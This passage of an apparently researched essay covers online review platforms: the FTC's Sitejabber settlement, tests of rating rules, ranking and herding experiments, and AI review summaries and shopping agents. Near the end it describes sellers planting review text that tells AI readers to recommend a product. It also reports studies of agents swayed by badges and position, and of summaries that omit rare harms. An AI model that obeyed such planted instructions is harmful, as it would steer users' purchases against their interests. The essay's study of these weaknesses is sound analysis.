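The company, now called SmartCustomer, disagreed with the FTC about its intentions and the effect of the ratings. SmartCustomer (2024) argued that checkout reviews are legitimate feedback from real customers and that it had labeled them. The labels described a "verified site experience", and readers had to hover over them to learn that the product had not yet been delivered. In early 2024 the company moved the checkout reviews of businesses to a separate tab and stopped offering the product surveys. It says it made these changes because of rules the FTC had proposed, but the FTC says the company was responding to its investigation.

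All five FTC commissioners voted for the complaint and a proposed settlement. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) argued that mixing checkout ratings with ratings from people who had used the product made the entire star rating deceptive. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (30 December 2024) bars Sitejabber for 20 years from misrepresenting how it collects, moderates or displays ratings. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It paid nothing, according to *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform With Misrepresenting Product Reviews*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The FTC says each later violation could cost up to $51,744.

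### A test for weighting

Before looking at the weights, one should check that the ratings measure what readers think they measure, which Sitejabber's did not. If they do, one can test whether the scoring rule favors praise or criticism by reversing the stars, so that fives become ones and fours become twos, while keeping every reviewer's identity, purchase record and date the same. A neutral rule should then turn a score of s into 6 − s.

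If every rating is reversed, so that five stars become one and four become two, the score should reverse too. The plain mean passes this test, since the kettle's 100 ratings go from an average of 4.25 to 1.75. The rule that excludes one-star ratings fails badly. It gave the kettle 4.61, so the reversed score should be 1.39, but it gives 3.5 because it drops the 70 ratings that are now one star. Booking.com's recency weights pass because they depend on a review's date and not on its rating. The Bayesian average with m = 4.0 fails when there are few ratings. Five fives give 4.2, so five ones should give 1.8, but they give 3.4. With so few ratings, much of the score comes from the platform's value of m, but that share shrinks as real ratings arrive.

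A rule can pass this test and still favor some people over others. If Yelp's software excludes newcomers whatever they write, reversing the stars doesn't change which reviews it excludes. To measure the effect of excluding newcomers, Yelp would need to compare the ratings of genuine newcomers with those of regulars. If the two groups largely agree, the exclusion has little effect on the score, but if they disagree, the score reflects the opinions of regulars rather than those of all genuine diners. Stringency corrections need a different safeguard, a label identifying the score as an estimate of quality.

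Better weights may not help when tastes differ. *Beyond the Stars* (2026) argues that pooled ratings can help consumers who would all rank products the same way, but may fail when different products suit different people. Suppose 100 large families give a big, heavy kettle 5 stars and 100 people who live alone give it 2. The mean of 3.5 matches neither group's opinion. Counting the families' ratings three times as heavily raises the score to 4.25, which still matches neither. Two separate scores would show each group how similar households rated the kettle.

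## How ranking and visible scores shape later opinions

A displayed score summarizes past ratings and also influences future ones. An algorithm ranks products, shoppers mostly look at those near the top, and some shoppers buy and rate them. The algorithm then uses these clicks, purchases and ratings to rank the products again. A small choice by the software can therefore later look like the preference of a large majority.

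Suppose a shop sells two equally good kettles, and its software happens to list kettle A first. A sells four times as many as B, so after a year A has 200 ratings and B has 50, and both average 4.6. If the shop uses a Bayesian average with 20 imaginary ratings of 4.0 stars, A scores 4.55 and B scores 4.43, so a ranking by score keeps A first. By the time A has 1,000 ratings and B has 250, the scores have almost converged, at 4.59 and 4.56, but A is still ahead and 80% of buyers have chosen it. A has this majority because the software listed it first, even though all the ratings are genuine.

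### How position affects clicks and purchases

Products at the top of a list usually sell well, but this may be because they are better, not because of their position. Separating the two explanations requires randomizing the order. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, used data from an experiment by the travel site Expedia, covering 166,036 hotel searches between November 2012 and June 2013. About a third of the searches showed hotels in random order, and the rest used Expedia's usual ranking.

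When Expedia listed hotels in random order, travelers clicked on about 4% of them. They were 6 percentage points more likely to click on a hotel in the first five places than on one below twentieth place. But once they had clicked on a hotel, its position did not affect whether they booked it. In Expedia's usual ranking, hotels near the top also got more bookings per click, presumably because the algorithm had put more suitable hotels there. A researcher who saw only that ranking would have overestimated the effect of position.

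Expedia released only searches with at least one click and included a disproportionate number that ended in a booking, so the figures may not hold for all its visitors. Still, they suggest that position has more effect on which hotels people consider than on what they think of them. A high position would then bring a hotel more guests and more ratings, but not necessarily better ones. The number of ratings would partly reflect how prominently the platform displayed the hotel.

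A good ranking saves people time, so shuffling every list would be a poor remedy. Ursu estimated that ordering hotels by how well they suited travelers would have benefited each traveler by $28.69 on average, and that at least 40% of this gain would have come from easier searching.

### Information cascades

Even perfectly rational people may follow a crowd against their own information. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people who choose in turn between two neighboring restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favor B, but the person whose tip favors A chooses first.

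The first person has a tip for A and goes there. The second person's tip for B cancels out the first person's tip, which leaves the 51% chance that A is better, so the second person also picks A. The third person learns nothing from the second person's choice, because the second would have gone to A with either tip. The same reasoning applies to everyone who follows. All 100 people eat at A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

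Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) independently developed the same idea in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In an informational cascade, people do best to follow those ahead of them, regardless of their own information. In the basic model, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and each person has a private impression that is right with probability p. People see earlier decisions but not the impressions behind them, and toss a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced. The table shows one possible sequence for a kettle, with p = 0.7.

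| Shopper | Private impression | Earlier purchases | Probability that the kettle is good, as the shopper sees it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Good | 0 | 70% | Buys |
| Bob | Good | 1 | 84% | Buys |
| Carol | Bad | 2 | 57% | Buys |
| Dan | Bad | 3 | 57% | Buys |
| Eve | Bad | 4 | 57% | Buys |

Carol starts from even odds. Ann's purchase shows that she had a good impression, which multiplies the odds that the kettle is good by 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33. Bob's purchase is weaker evidence, because he might have had a bad impression and tossed a coin. He would buy with probability 0.85 if the kettle were good and 0.65 if it were bad, so his purchase multiplies the odds by only 1.31, raising them to about 3.05 to 1. Carol's bad impression lowers them to 1.31 to 1, which still favors buying.

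Carol would have bought the kettle whatever her impression, so Dan learns nothing from her purchase. He and everyone after him face the same odds she did. The shop can report five purchases in a row, even though the five shoppers' pooled impressions would have put the probability that the kettle is good at only 30%.

The probability that the crowd eventually settles on the right decision is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

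If one shopper deciding alone is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), a million shoppers who see each other's purchases end up right only about 75% of the time. If they could see each other's impressions, they would almost certainly get it right.

Extra public information can make the outcome worse, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) show in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of later research. Suppose the shop's algorithm recommends or rejects each kettle and is right 71% of the time. Since that is slightly better than one person's impression, every shopper, including the first, should follow the algorithm. The crowd is then right 71% of the time, compared with 75% without the algorithm. Thousands of purchases would look independent but would only repeat the algorithm's recommendations, adding no evidence.

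Cascades are also fragile. If a magazine test no more accurate than Ann's impression found the kettle bad, the next shopper would go by their own impression again. Reviews reveal more than purchases because buyers describe what they learned from using the product, so the model fits best-seller lists better than written reviews. But shoppers who decide against a kettle usually leave no review, so their doubts stay private, as in the model.

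Banerjee concludes that a group may do better if its first few members cannot see each other's choices. A review site could apply this by hiding the current score until a customer submits a rating.

### A music market with eight histories

Nobody can rerun a real market to see whether another product might have won. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this problem by building a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

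In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant. In the second, participants who could see download counts saw the songs in a single column with the most popular at the top. In all eight worlds of both experiments, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose independently. Download counts also made a song's success harder to predict, since its share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment.

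The second experiment made popularity easier to see and also put popular songs where people would look first. Comparing the two experiments therefore does not show how much of the increase came from the counts and how much from the order. Shoppers also see both together, since a best-selling kettle often ranks high and has many ratings.

The results also show why popularity is easy to misread. Within one world, participants seemed to agree about which songs were good, and the winners' success looked predictable in retrospect. Only a comparison with the other worlds showed how much of that agreement was due to chance. A shopper looking at a best-seller list can't make this comparison because they see just one world.

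In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts showed people popularity information that inverted the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not persist across the market as a whole.

### The effect of one random vote

A single vote can change later opinions. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on a news site where users voted each other's comments up or down. They randomly gave some new comments an up-vote and others a down-vote, and compared them with comments they left alone. The experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News.

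The first person to see a comment with a random up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up, and these comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average. Random down-votes attracted further down-votes, but they also prompted other users to correct them with up-votes, and the two responses cancelled out in the long run.

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a blog post about the study, says that the random votes drew attention to comments and increased voting. The share of up-votes also changed within groups of similar users, which suggests that the votes changed opinions too. The researchers found little evidence that up-votes mainly attracted people who were already positive.

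Positive herding occurred in the politics, business, and culture and society categories, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun". Watts suggested to MIT News that users might have corrected down-votes because the site was generally positive, and questioned whether the same would happen elsewhere.

Shops also differ from the news site in who can correct an unfair rating. Anyone who reads a comment can vote on it, but usually only buyers rate a product, and a bad score discourages people from buying. The effect of an unfair one-star review could therefore last longer in a shop than the effect of a down-vote did on the news site. An unfair five-star review attracts buyers, who may then contradict it.

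How long the first rating matters depends on how strongly later raters follow the score. Suppose a kettle's first rating is an invented five stars, while real buyers would give it three on average. If each buyer's rating lies a fraction h of the way from their own opinion to the current average, the distortion after n ratings shrinks roughly in proportion to

1 / n^(1 − h)

After 100 ratings, the score is 3.02 if buyers ignore it when rating, 3.05 if they move their ratings a fifth of the way towards it, and 3.23 if they move them halfway. Deleting the invented review would not remove its influence on the other 99 ratings. That influence also reduces the effective number of reviewers.

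### Why popularity rankings can favor small groups

These experiments fit the idea that the rich get richer, in that popular items attract more attention and become more popular. In *The Few-get-richer*, Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019) found, less obviously, that when a ranking contains two kinds of item, one kind can collect more clicks in total when it has fewer items.

In one experiment, 786 people recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk said whether they were cat people, dog people or neither, then chose one of 20 hidden photos from a list of buttons labeled as cats or dogs. The cat photos started at the top. In some groups the order stayed fixed, while in others the most-clicked photos moved up.

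| Dog photos among the 20 | Share of clicks on dogs, fixed order | Share of clicks on dogs, popularity order |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 44% | 53% |
| 12 | 37% | 69% |
| 8 | 40% | 76% |
| 3 | 27% | 71% |

Three dog photos got far fewer clicks than 17 dog photos when the order was fixed, but far more when photos were ranked by popularity. Of all participants, 55% preferred dogs and 30% preferred cats. If 100 people with this mix of preferences each clicked on their favorite animal, three dog photos would get about 18 clicks each, while 17 cat photos would get fewer than two each. The dog photos would quickly reach the top and then attract clicks from people with no preference. The researchers estimated that moving up one place made a photo 22% more likely to get a click, which compounds to a factor of about 44 over 19 places.

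The share was higher with eight dog photos than with three, contrary to the model's prediction. The eight-photo group happened to include more dog people, and when the researchers simulated groups with the same mix of participants, the share rose steadily as the number of dog photos fell. Each result comes from a single sequence of about 100 people. Since early clicks can affect all later clicks, repeating the experiment could give noticeably different percentages.

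The rich-get-richer effect makes popularity a noisy guide to quality, whereas vote splitting biases it in a predictable direction. Suppose a kettle has 95 favorable reviews and five complaints, and the site ranks reviews by votes. Readers who want to know what can go wrong will all vote for the same five reviews, while everyone else's votes are spread over 95. The complaints may then take the top places, although only 5% of reviewers complained. This ranking can be useful to a shopper, but it poorly reflects what most customers think.

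Germano and colleagues also warn that banning some sources of false news could increase total traffic to those that remain. By the same logic, a site that deleted only some of the fake complaints about a kettle might make the others more prominent. The researchers recommend that ranking algorithms account for the number of items of each kind.

### How reviews reach the top

Amazon orders its "Top reviews" partly by machine-learned factors, but even a plain count of helpful votes would favor reviews the site had already displayed prominently. Suppose two reviews are equally useful and 5% of readers vote for each. If 10,000 people see the first and 1,000 see the second, the first gets 500 votes and the second gets 50. Dividing votes by views would show that they are equally useful, but the site can do this only if it records which reviews people actually saw.

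The order of reviews can affect sales even if the average rating barely changes. *The effect of individual online reviews on purchase likelihood* (Vana and Lambrecht, 2021) studied a British online retailer that put the newest review first. Each new review pushed the others down, so the researchers could compare purchases shortly before and after a five-star review replaced a less favorable one at the top. Shoppers were more likely to buy when it replaced a one-star or two-star review, even after the researchers accounted for the average rating. Individual reviews mattered more if the product description was short or earlier ratings varied widely, both of which give shoppers more reason to be unsure.

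About 19% of the retailer's reviews gave three stars or fewer, so a newest-first rule would put one of these at the top roughly a fifth of the time. A shop that always put a five-star review there could increase sales without deleting or changing any reviews. Newest-first pages also give each review only a short time at the top. Vana and Lambrecht matched 88 customers' purchases to their reviews, and in 60 cases at least one other review had appeared between the customer's visit and their own review. A review ranked first by helpful votes can stay at the top much longer, which gives it more influence on later customers. An AI summary above all the reviews might have the same effect.

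Spero's 2025 study of Amazon's first-page reviews suggests that machine-written reviews can reach these prominent places too. However, Wang and colleagues found with Yelp's writing guidance that extra length does not guarantee helpful votes. Neither study measured how the affected reviews changed what people bought.

### How far success follows quality

The music market suggests that quality only partly offsets a biased start. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who chose without seeing download counts. Better songs did better on average in the eight worlds. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other outcome was possible. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank, while the best songs varied most in their share of downloads, so one of the best songs could be a modest success in one world and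 a huge hit in another.

This definition of quality suits the question of whether ratings reflect people's own opinions, because it lets researchers compare what people choose alone with what they choose after seeing others' choices. It would be odd for kettles, since a popular kettle can still leak. The researchers expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and media attention add to it.

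Products that people use for months may be harder to misjudge than songs. Buyers will complain about a leaking kettle however high it starts, and the travelers Ursu studied were no more likely to book a hotel because it was at the top of a random list. But these checks work only on products that people have noticed. They can bring down a bad kettle that the algorithm put first, but they do much less for a good one on the fourth page, which may never get enough buyers for its quality to become known.

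Popularity therefore separates excellent products from terrible ones more reliably than it orders those in between. Most shoppers have already ruled out the terrible products and are choosing among several decent ones, where an early ranking advantage can easily outweigh a small difference in quality.

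## AI summaries and shopping assistants that speak for reviewers

An AI review summary usually appears above the top-ranked review, so it can influence shoppers who never open a review. It also reads as if many people were speaking, although a model selected its topics, verdict and wording. In Google's *AI-powered review summaries*, a documentation page for app developers, a sample summary of San Francisco's Ferry Building begins "Visitors say" and mentions "many praising the views of the bay".

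### How platforms make summaries

Apple has described how it generates the review summaries it added to its App Store with iOS 18.4. Software first removes reviews that contain spam, profanity or fraud. A language model then breaks each remaining review into "insights", short statements that each express one sentiment about one topic. For a kettle, these might be "boils quickly" and "lid feels flimsy". A second model gives each insight a topic name, and software merges names that mean the same thing.

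The system then picks topics mainly by how often they come up, but also by balance, relevance, helpfulness and freshness. It selects representative insights for each topic, and a third model turns these into a paragraph of 100 to 300 characters, or roughly 15 to 50 words. Apple trained that model first on summaries by human experts, then on its own drafts paired with versions people had edited.

Two of Apple's rules affect whose opinions reach the reader. The system gives low priority to experiences outside the app, such as the quality of the food in reviews of a delivery app, although customers may care more about the food than the app itself. The insights it selects must also be consistent with the app's overall rating, which prevents a few angry reviews from dominating the summary but also carries over any error in the rating. If fake five-star ratings have raised the overall rating, the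 summary should become more favorable too, and its agreement with the rating will not be independent confirmation.

Amazon uses only written reviews from verified purchases, so customers who leave stars without text have no influence on its summaries. Shoppers can tap a feature, such as "ease of use", to see the reviews that mention it. Tripadvisor summarizes hotels that have received enough English reviews in the past 12 months, according to Hospitality Net's *Tripadvisor Launches AI-Powered Hotel Review Summaries*. In a post about these summaries, Varuni G. and Raja H. explain that readers can compare a summary's description of cleanliness, for example, with the quotes behind it. Such links help readers catch invented claims but are less useful for finding omissions, because no sentence in the summary links to a complaint the model left out.

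A shop with millions of products also has to control costs. Sahin, Eseoglu and colleagues, in *Customer Review Summarization in Production with Large Language Models for e-Commerce Platforms*, describe the system at Hepsiburada, a large Turkish online shop, which covers about 300,000 products. The system gives the model a sample of reviews with the same spread of star ratings as the full set, favoring reviews likely to be informative. It uses a more capable model for phones and laptops than for books. GPT-4.1 then scores each summary, and the system rewrites weak ones up to three times.

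Hepsiburada instructs its AI to write a "persuasive and objective" summary that leaves out shipping, packaging and sellers. Being persuasive conflicts with being objective whenever an objective account would put buyers off. The company's main business goal for the feature is to shorten the time between viewing a product and ordering it.

The developers' own checks are only partly reassuring. Apple had people judge thousands of sample summaries, including on whether they faithfully represented the reviews. It concluded that the system works but gave no error rates. At Hepsiburada, human annotators gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries an average of 9.31 out of 10 and GPT-4.1's 9.23. The company still chose GPT-4.1, partly because Gemini sometimes shifted the sentiment, which suggests that a summary can score well while distorting reviewers' opinions. The automated judge was also too lenient with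 a local model's poor summaries, scoring them 6.58 when people gave them 4.52.

### Rare but serious complaints

A system that summarizes common themes can leave out what a customer most needs to know. Which?'s *The hidden dangers behind Tripadvisor's AI hotel summaries* reports that several guests at a hotel on Turkey's Antalya coast had described repeated sexual harassment by male staff. Tripadvisor's summary called the service "friendly" and came closest to the allegations in mentioning lapses "noted by a few". Which? also found that the summary for a resort in Cancun praised its "immaculate cleanliness", although several guests, including a wedding party, had reported falling ill.

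Which? chose striking cases, so they don't show how often this happens. But Tripadvisor told Which? that its summaries identify the most common themes in recent reviews, and that rule makes these omissions likely. Suppose 2% of a hotel's reviews report food poisoning and the model reads 65 reviews, the average number behind each summary in *The Effect of Review Summary*, a study of 619 hotels by Cheng, Gao and colleagues. The chance that none of the 65 mentions food poisoning is 0.98 to the 65th power, or 27%. On average about one will, which is too few to make a common theme. The summary could accurately reflect what most guests think and still leave a traveler with a false sense of safety, which a quick look at the one-star reviews would correct.

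Short summaries also lose what makes a place different. Juanjo Rodriguez of the hotel data company Lighthouse complained to PhocusWire, a travel trade publication, that summaries all look very similar and that "you could say the exact same thing about the hotel next door".

### Whether summaries keep the reviewer's tone

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews, one at a time. GPT-4o-mini labeled each review and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted a framing change whenever the two labels differed. The table shows the total number of changes in each direction.

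| Model | Framing changed | Summary more positive than review | Summary more negative than review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

The most common change was from positive to neutral, so the models mostly toned opinions down. This may affect a larger share of complaints than of praise, because there are fewer complaints. GPT-3.5-turbo changed 7.4% of all reviews from positive to neutral and 3.9% from negative to neutral. If 70% of the reviews were positive and 15% negative, it neutralized about one in nine positive reviews and one in four negative ones.

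Some of these changes are probably labeling errors. In a check on 500 Amazon reviews, GPT-4o-mini's verdict matched the reviewer's star rating 92% of the time. If it mislabeled 8% of texts at random, the labels would differ for about 15% of pairs (1 − 0.92²) even if every summary were faithful. That is almost exactly the rate for three of the four models. Labeling errors probably account for fewer changes than this, since a confusing review may mislead the labeler the same way twice, and some reviewers' stars don't match their words. Still, only Phi-3-mini's rate is clearly too high for labeling errors to explain.

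The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), covers more models and gives a higher average of 26.4%. Two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, changed the framing of 27.8% and 26.5% of Amazon reviews. The sample also seems to have changed, so these figures don't show that newer models are worse. The first version describes the reviews as random, but Alessa and colleagues told peer reviewers that they had used the 1,000 longest, which averaged about 2,200 tokens, or over 1,600 words. Very few Amazon reviews are close to that long.

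One peer reviewer objected that the study had no human summarizers for comparison, so it couldn't show whether people would do better. The models are also small or old by late-2026 standards, and each summary covered a single review. The study is therefore better evidence that a summary can change a review's tone than of how often shops' summaries do.

### What a distorted summary does to a buyer

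The later version added an experiment on purchases. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets and headlamps. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. The university calls this "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points. Participants were also willing to pay 4.5% more for a product after reading its summary.

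However, the researchers used only summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, so their result measures the effect of a bad summary rather than an average one. In the first version's figures, about 4% of each model's summaries made this error. If a 32-point effect applies to 4% of summaries, the average effect is about 1.3 points, before subtracting any purchases lost when a summary makes praise sound neutral.

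ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* reports that the models tend to lean positive. The first version's figures do not support this, since only Llama-3.2-3B raised the tone more often than it lowered it, and the difference was slight. Even without an overall positive lean, a company whose kettle gets a wrongly favorable summary could gain a great deal, and its competitors would have no obvious way to find out why.

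### How summaries affect later reviews

Summaries may also change the reviews people write later. Tripadvisor began showing AI summaries for some hotels in November 2023, while Expedia did not have them. Cheng and colleagues compared 619 hotels in Texas, California and New York on both sites during the three months before and after the launch. An improvement in a hotel's service should affect its reviews on both sites, so a change on Tripadvisor alone is more likely to come from the summaries.

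Relative to Expedia, the number of new reviews per month on Tripadvisor fell by about 18%, and their average rating rose by 0.056 stars. Reviews became about 4% shorter, though the evidence for this is weaker. The share of strongly negative reviews fell by 1.2 percentage points overall and by 2.1 points at hotels with fewer than four stars, with no clear change at higher-class hotels.

The loss of negative reviews could explain most of the increase in ratings. If strongly negative reviews average 1.5 stars and the others 4.5, cutting the strongly negative share by 1.2 percentage points raises the overall average by 0.036 stars, about two-thirds of the observed rise. The remaining guests would then have become only slightly more generous.

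Cheng and colleagues suggest that guests see less reason to write a review when a summary already covers what they would say. This fits the finding that the number of reviews fell more where the summary was easier to read or drew on more reviews. But complaints declined most, which is odd because the summaries were strongly positive. A guest whose complaint is missing from the summary would seem to have more reason to post it. Perhaps some unhappy guests concluded that their experience was unusual, but the study cannot show what people who stayed silent were thinking.

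New reviews also came to resemble the summaries in topic, sentiment, length and readability, and used less concrete language. This change, which the researchers call a learning effect, is statistically clear but very small. Topic similarity, which can range from 0 to 1, rose by 0.007. The researchers attribute the effect mainly to inexperienced reviewers, but the estimates for inexperienced and experienced reviewers were almost the same, at 0.006 and 0.005, so the evidence for a difference is weak.

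The before-and-after comparison has other limits. Anything else Tripadvisor changed in the same three months would look like an effect of the summaries, and Tripadvisor chose which hotels got them. Review trends on the two sites were similar before the launch, which makes the main results more credible, but three months is too short to show whether guests wrote fewer reviews permanently or only while the feature was new.

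Tripadvisor's summaries can be favorable even if models tone down praise, as Alessa and colleagues found. The summaries averaged 0.87 on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, but a high score doesn't require strong praise. The software adds up positive and negative words and then compresses the total, so a paragraph with the word "good" four times and nothing negative scores about 0.89. Combining many reviews can also make a summary more one-sided than the reviews are, even if the model softens each one. If 80% of guests like the rooms, 80% like the location and 80% like the food, a summary of the most common view is favorable on all three and leaves out the guests who were dissatisfied.

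Since Tripadvisor bases summaries on recent reviews, any influence on new reviews also feeds into later summaries. Suppose each summary is d stars more favorable than the reviews it covers, and each guest's review moves a fraction h of the way from their own opinion to the summary. The reviews then settle

hd / (1 − h)

stars above guests' own opinions, and the summary settles d / (1 − h) stars above them. If d is 0.3 and h is 0.2, the reviews end up 0.075 stars too high and the summary 0.375. The loop therefore makes the distortion larger but does not increase it without limit. Nobody has measured d or h for real summaries.

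### Whether summaries increase sales

*When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com. AI summaries of reviews increased purchases. They also led users to spend less effort reading detailed reviews and to look at more hotels instead. The summaries increased orders especially when they added something the human reviews did not make obvious.

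Looking at more hotels could well help travelers, who otherwise tend to consider only those at the top of a list. But the accuracy of the summary then matters more, because fewer people read the reviews that would expose a mistake. Higher sales aren't proof that customers chose better, since the misleading summaries in Alessa and colleagues' experiment also made people more eager to buy.

The evidence from Amazon is less direct. Wang and Wang, in *Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?*, followed 3,781 products from February 2023 to February 2024, about 40% of which received summaries. After Amazon introduced the feature in August 2023, sales of the products with summaries rose about 16% relative to the rest. The gain was about 18% for products whose features buyers can check before buying and 10% for those they have to try. Visits to product pages did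 not change. This is what one would expect if the summaries caused the rise, because shoppers see a summary only after opening the page.

The 16% figure is surprisingly large. At launch, Amazon showed the summaries to only some mobile shoppers in the United States. If a quarter of a product's potential buyers saw its summary, their purchases would have to rise by over 60% to lift total sales by 16%. The feature may have reached many more people by February 2024, but Amazon also chose which products got summaries and may have favored ones that were about to sell well anyway. Wang and Wang estimated sales from Amazon's sales ranks, which adds uncertainty. The Trip.com experiment is better evidence that summaries increase purchases, but the size of the effect on Amazon remains doubtful.

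Wang and Wang also found a larger effect for products whose ratings varied more. They suggest that a summary helps most when reviews conflict. A shopper then relies heavily on which side the model emphasizes, and one who reads "customers praise the kettle's speed" may never learn that a third of them returned it.

### Assistants and agents that read ratings

Shopping assistants are harder for outsiders to check than summaries. Everyone who opens a page sees the same summary, but an assistant writes a new answer for each user and may draw on different reviews each time. Tripadvisor told Which? that its chat assistant, Ollie, selects reviews by detail and recency and matches them by language and context. Which? found cases where the reviews didn't match the hotel the user had asked about, and Tripadvisor said it was looking into them.

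An agent goes further and makes the purchase. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to test what influences such purchases. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were each shown a page with eight products, such as staplers or fitness watches, and asked to pick a good one for a typical person. The researchers randomly changed the products' positions, prices, average ratings, numbers of reviews and badges in 500 scenarios for each of eight product categories. This let them separate the effect of a rating from that of the product's quality.

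The table shows the estimated effects on a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The figures for review counts follow from the researchers' published coefficients.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
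| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The agents discounted advertising but responded strongly to the shop's own endorsement badge, even though the researchers had assigned it at random. On a real site, an algorithm may well award such a badge. The agent then passes that algorithm's judgment to a user who may think the agent has weighed customers' opinions.

These effects would make fake ratings very profitable. The score of the made-up kettle from the start rose from 4.2 to 4.36 when 40 software-run accounts added five-star ratings to the existing 160. If the agents treated kettles like the products in the experiment, those 40 ratings would raise the kettle's share of the agents' choices from 10% to between 21% and 33%, depending on the model.

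The agents also favored products with more reviews. Doubling the number of reviews raised a product's chance of selection by roughly 30% to 55%, although a second thousand reviews adds almost no information if reviewers' errors are even slightly correlated. People also give too much weight to the number of reviews, and Allouah and colleagues had no human comparison group, so their results don't show whether agents are more easily misled than shoppers.

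Agents did not use ratings consistently either. In a separate test, one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical alternatives, making it the best choice. GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 15% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 about 29%, and the older GPT-4o 72%. Bigger gaps between ratings reduced the errors.

Position helps explain such lapses. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to pick a product in the middle of the top row as to pick the same product in the bottom right corner. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when they received a plain text list with no page layout. Position affected only which hotels Ursu's Expedia travelers clicked on, but it affected the agents' final choice even though they could see every product's details at once.

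Allouah and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 chose the same fitness watch in 45% of trials, while the other two models chose it in about 25%. An update to a single model moved its preference from the bottom row to the top, so sellers could lose customers overnight although neither the products nor the reviews had changed. The study used models from 2025, so the exact figures are out of date. If thousands of people delegate their shopping to one model, its preferences will show up in sales figures as if thousands of people had made up their own minds.

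### When machines read what machines wrote

The agents in that experiment saw review counts and average ratings but no review text. An agent that reads reviews will also encounter machine-written ones, and it may not treat them as a person would. The closest evidence is *AI-AI Bias* (2024), which found that language models favor product descriptions written by language models. When human evaluators chose between descriptions written by people and by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, they preferred the human version about seven times in ten. The test with human evaluators was small and preliminary, and the models are now old.

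To test what sellers could do, Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. A single rewrite raised the product's share of purchases by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but some raised the share by more than 20 points.

Both experiments used product descriptions, which readers know come from the seller. If the same preference extends to reviews, a summary or an agent could give more weight to a chatbot's polished paragraph than to a kettle owner's "works fine, bit slow." Apple's and Hepsiburada's systems may be vulnerable because they look for insights or informative reviews, and a language model can easily produce text that seems insightful and informative. A direct test would give an agent reviews that express the same opinions in human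 and machine wording, and check whether its choices change.

Sellers could also borrow ICML's trick of planting instructions for chatbots, and post a review that tells any AI reader to recommend the kettle. Shoppers who read the review would probably ignore it or find it suspicious, but those who rely on an assistant might never see it.

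## How readers and markets respond

Invented and copied reviews mislead shoppers and benefit sellers only if shoppers believe them. Researchers have studied how readers respond through experiments on repeated opinions and fake reviews, and how markets respond through sales data from products whose sellers bought reviews.

### Whether people discount repeated sources

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether people care how many separate sources lie behind an apparent agreement. In one of their four experiments, participants read news articles about whether Japan's economy would improve. The articles that agreed drew on different original sources for some participants and on the same source for others. Both groups were equally confident in the conclusion.

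*The Illusion of Consensus* reports that the effect appeared even right after participants said that agreement among independent sources was more believable. If shoppers treat reviews the same way, they will count six reviews that repeat one model's judgment as six separate opinions.

Equal confidence can be reasonable, though. If four journalists could have quoted any economist and all chose the same one, their choice is some evidence that the economist is worth quoting. Participants may also have suspected that the four different economists relied on the same government statistics, which would make them less independent than they appeared.

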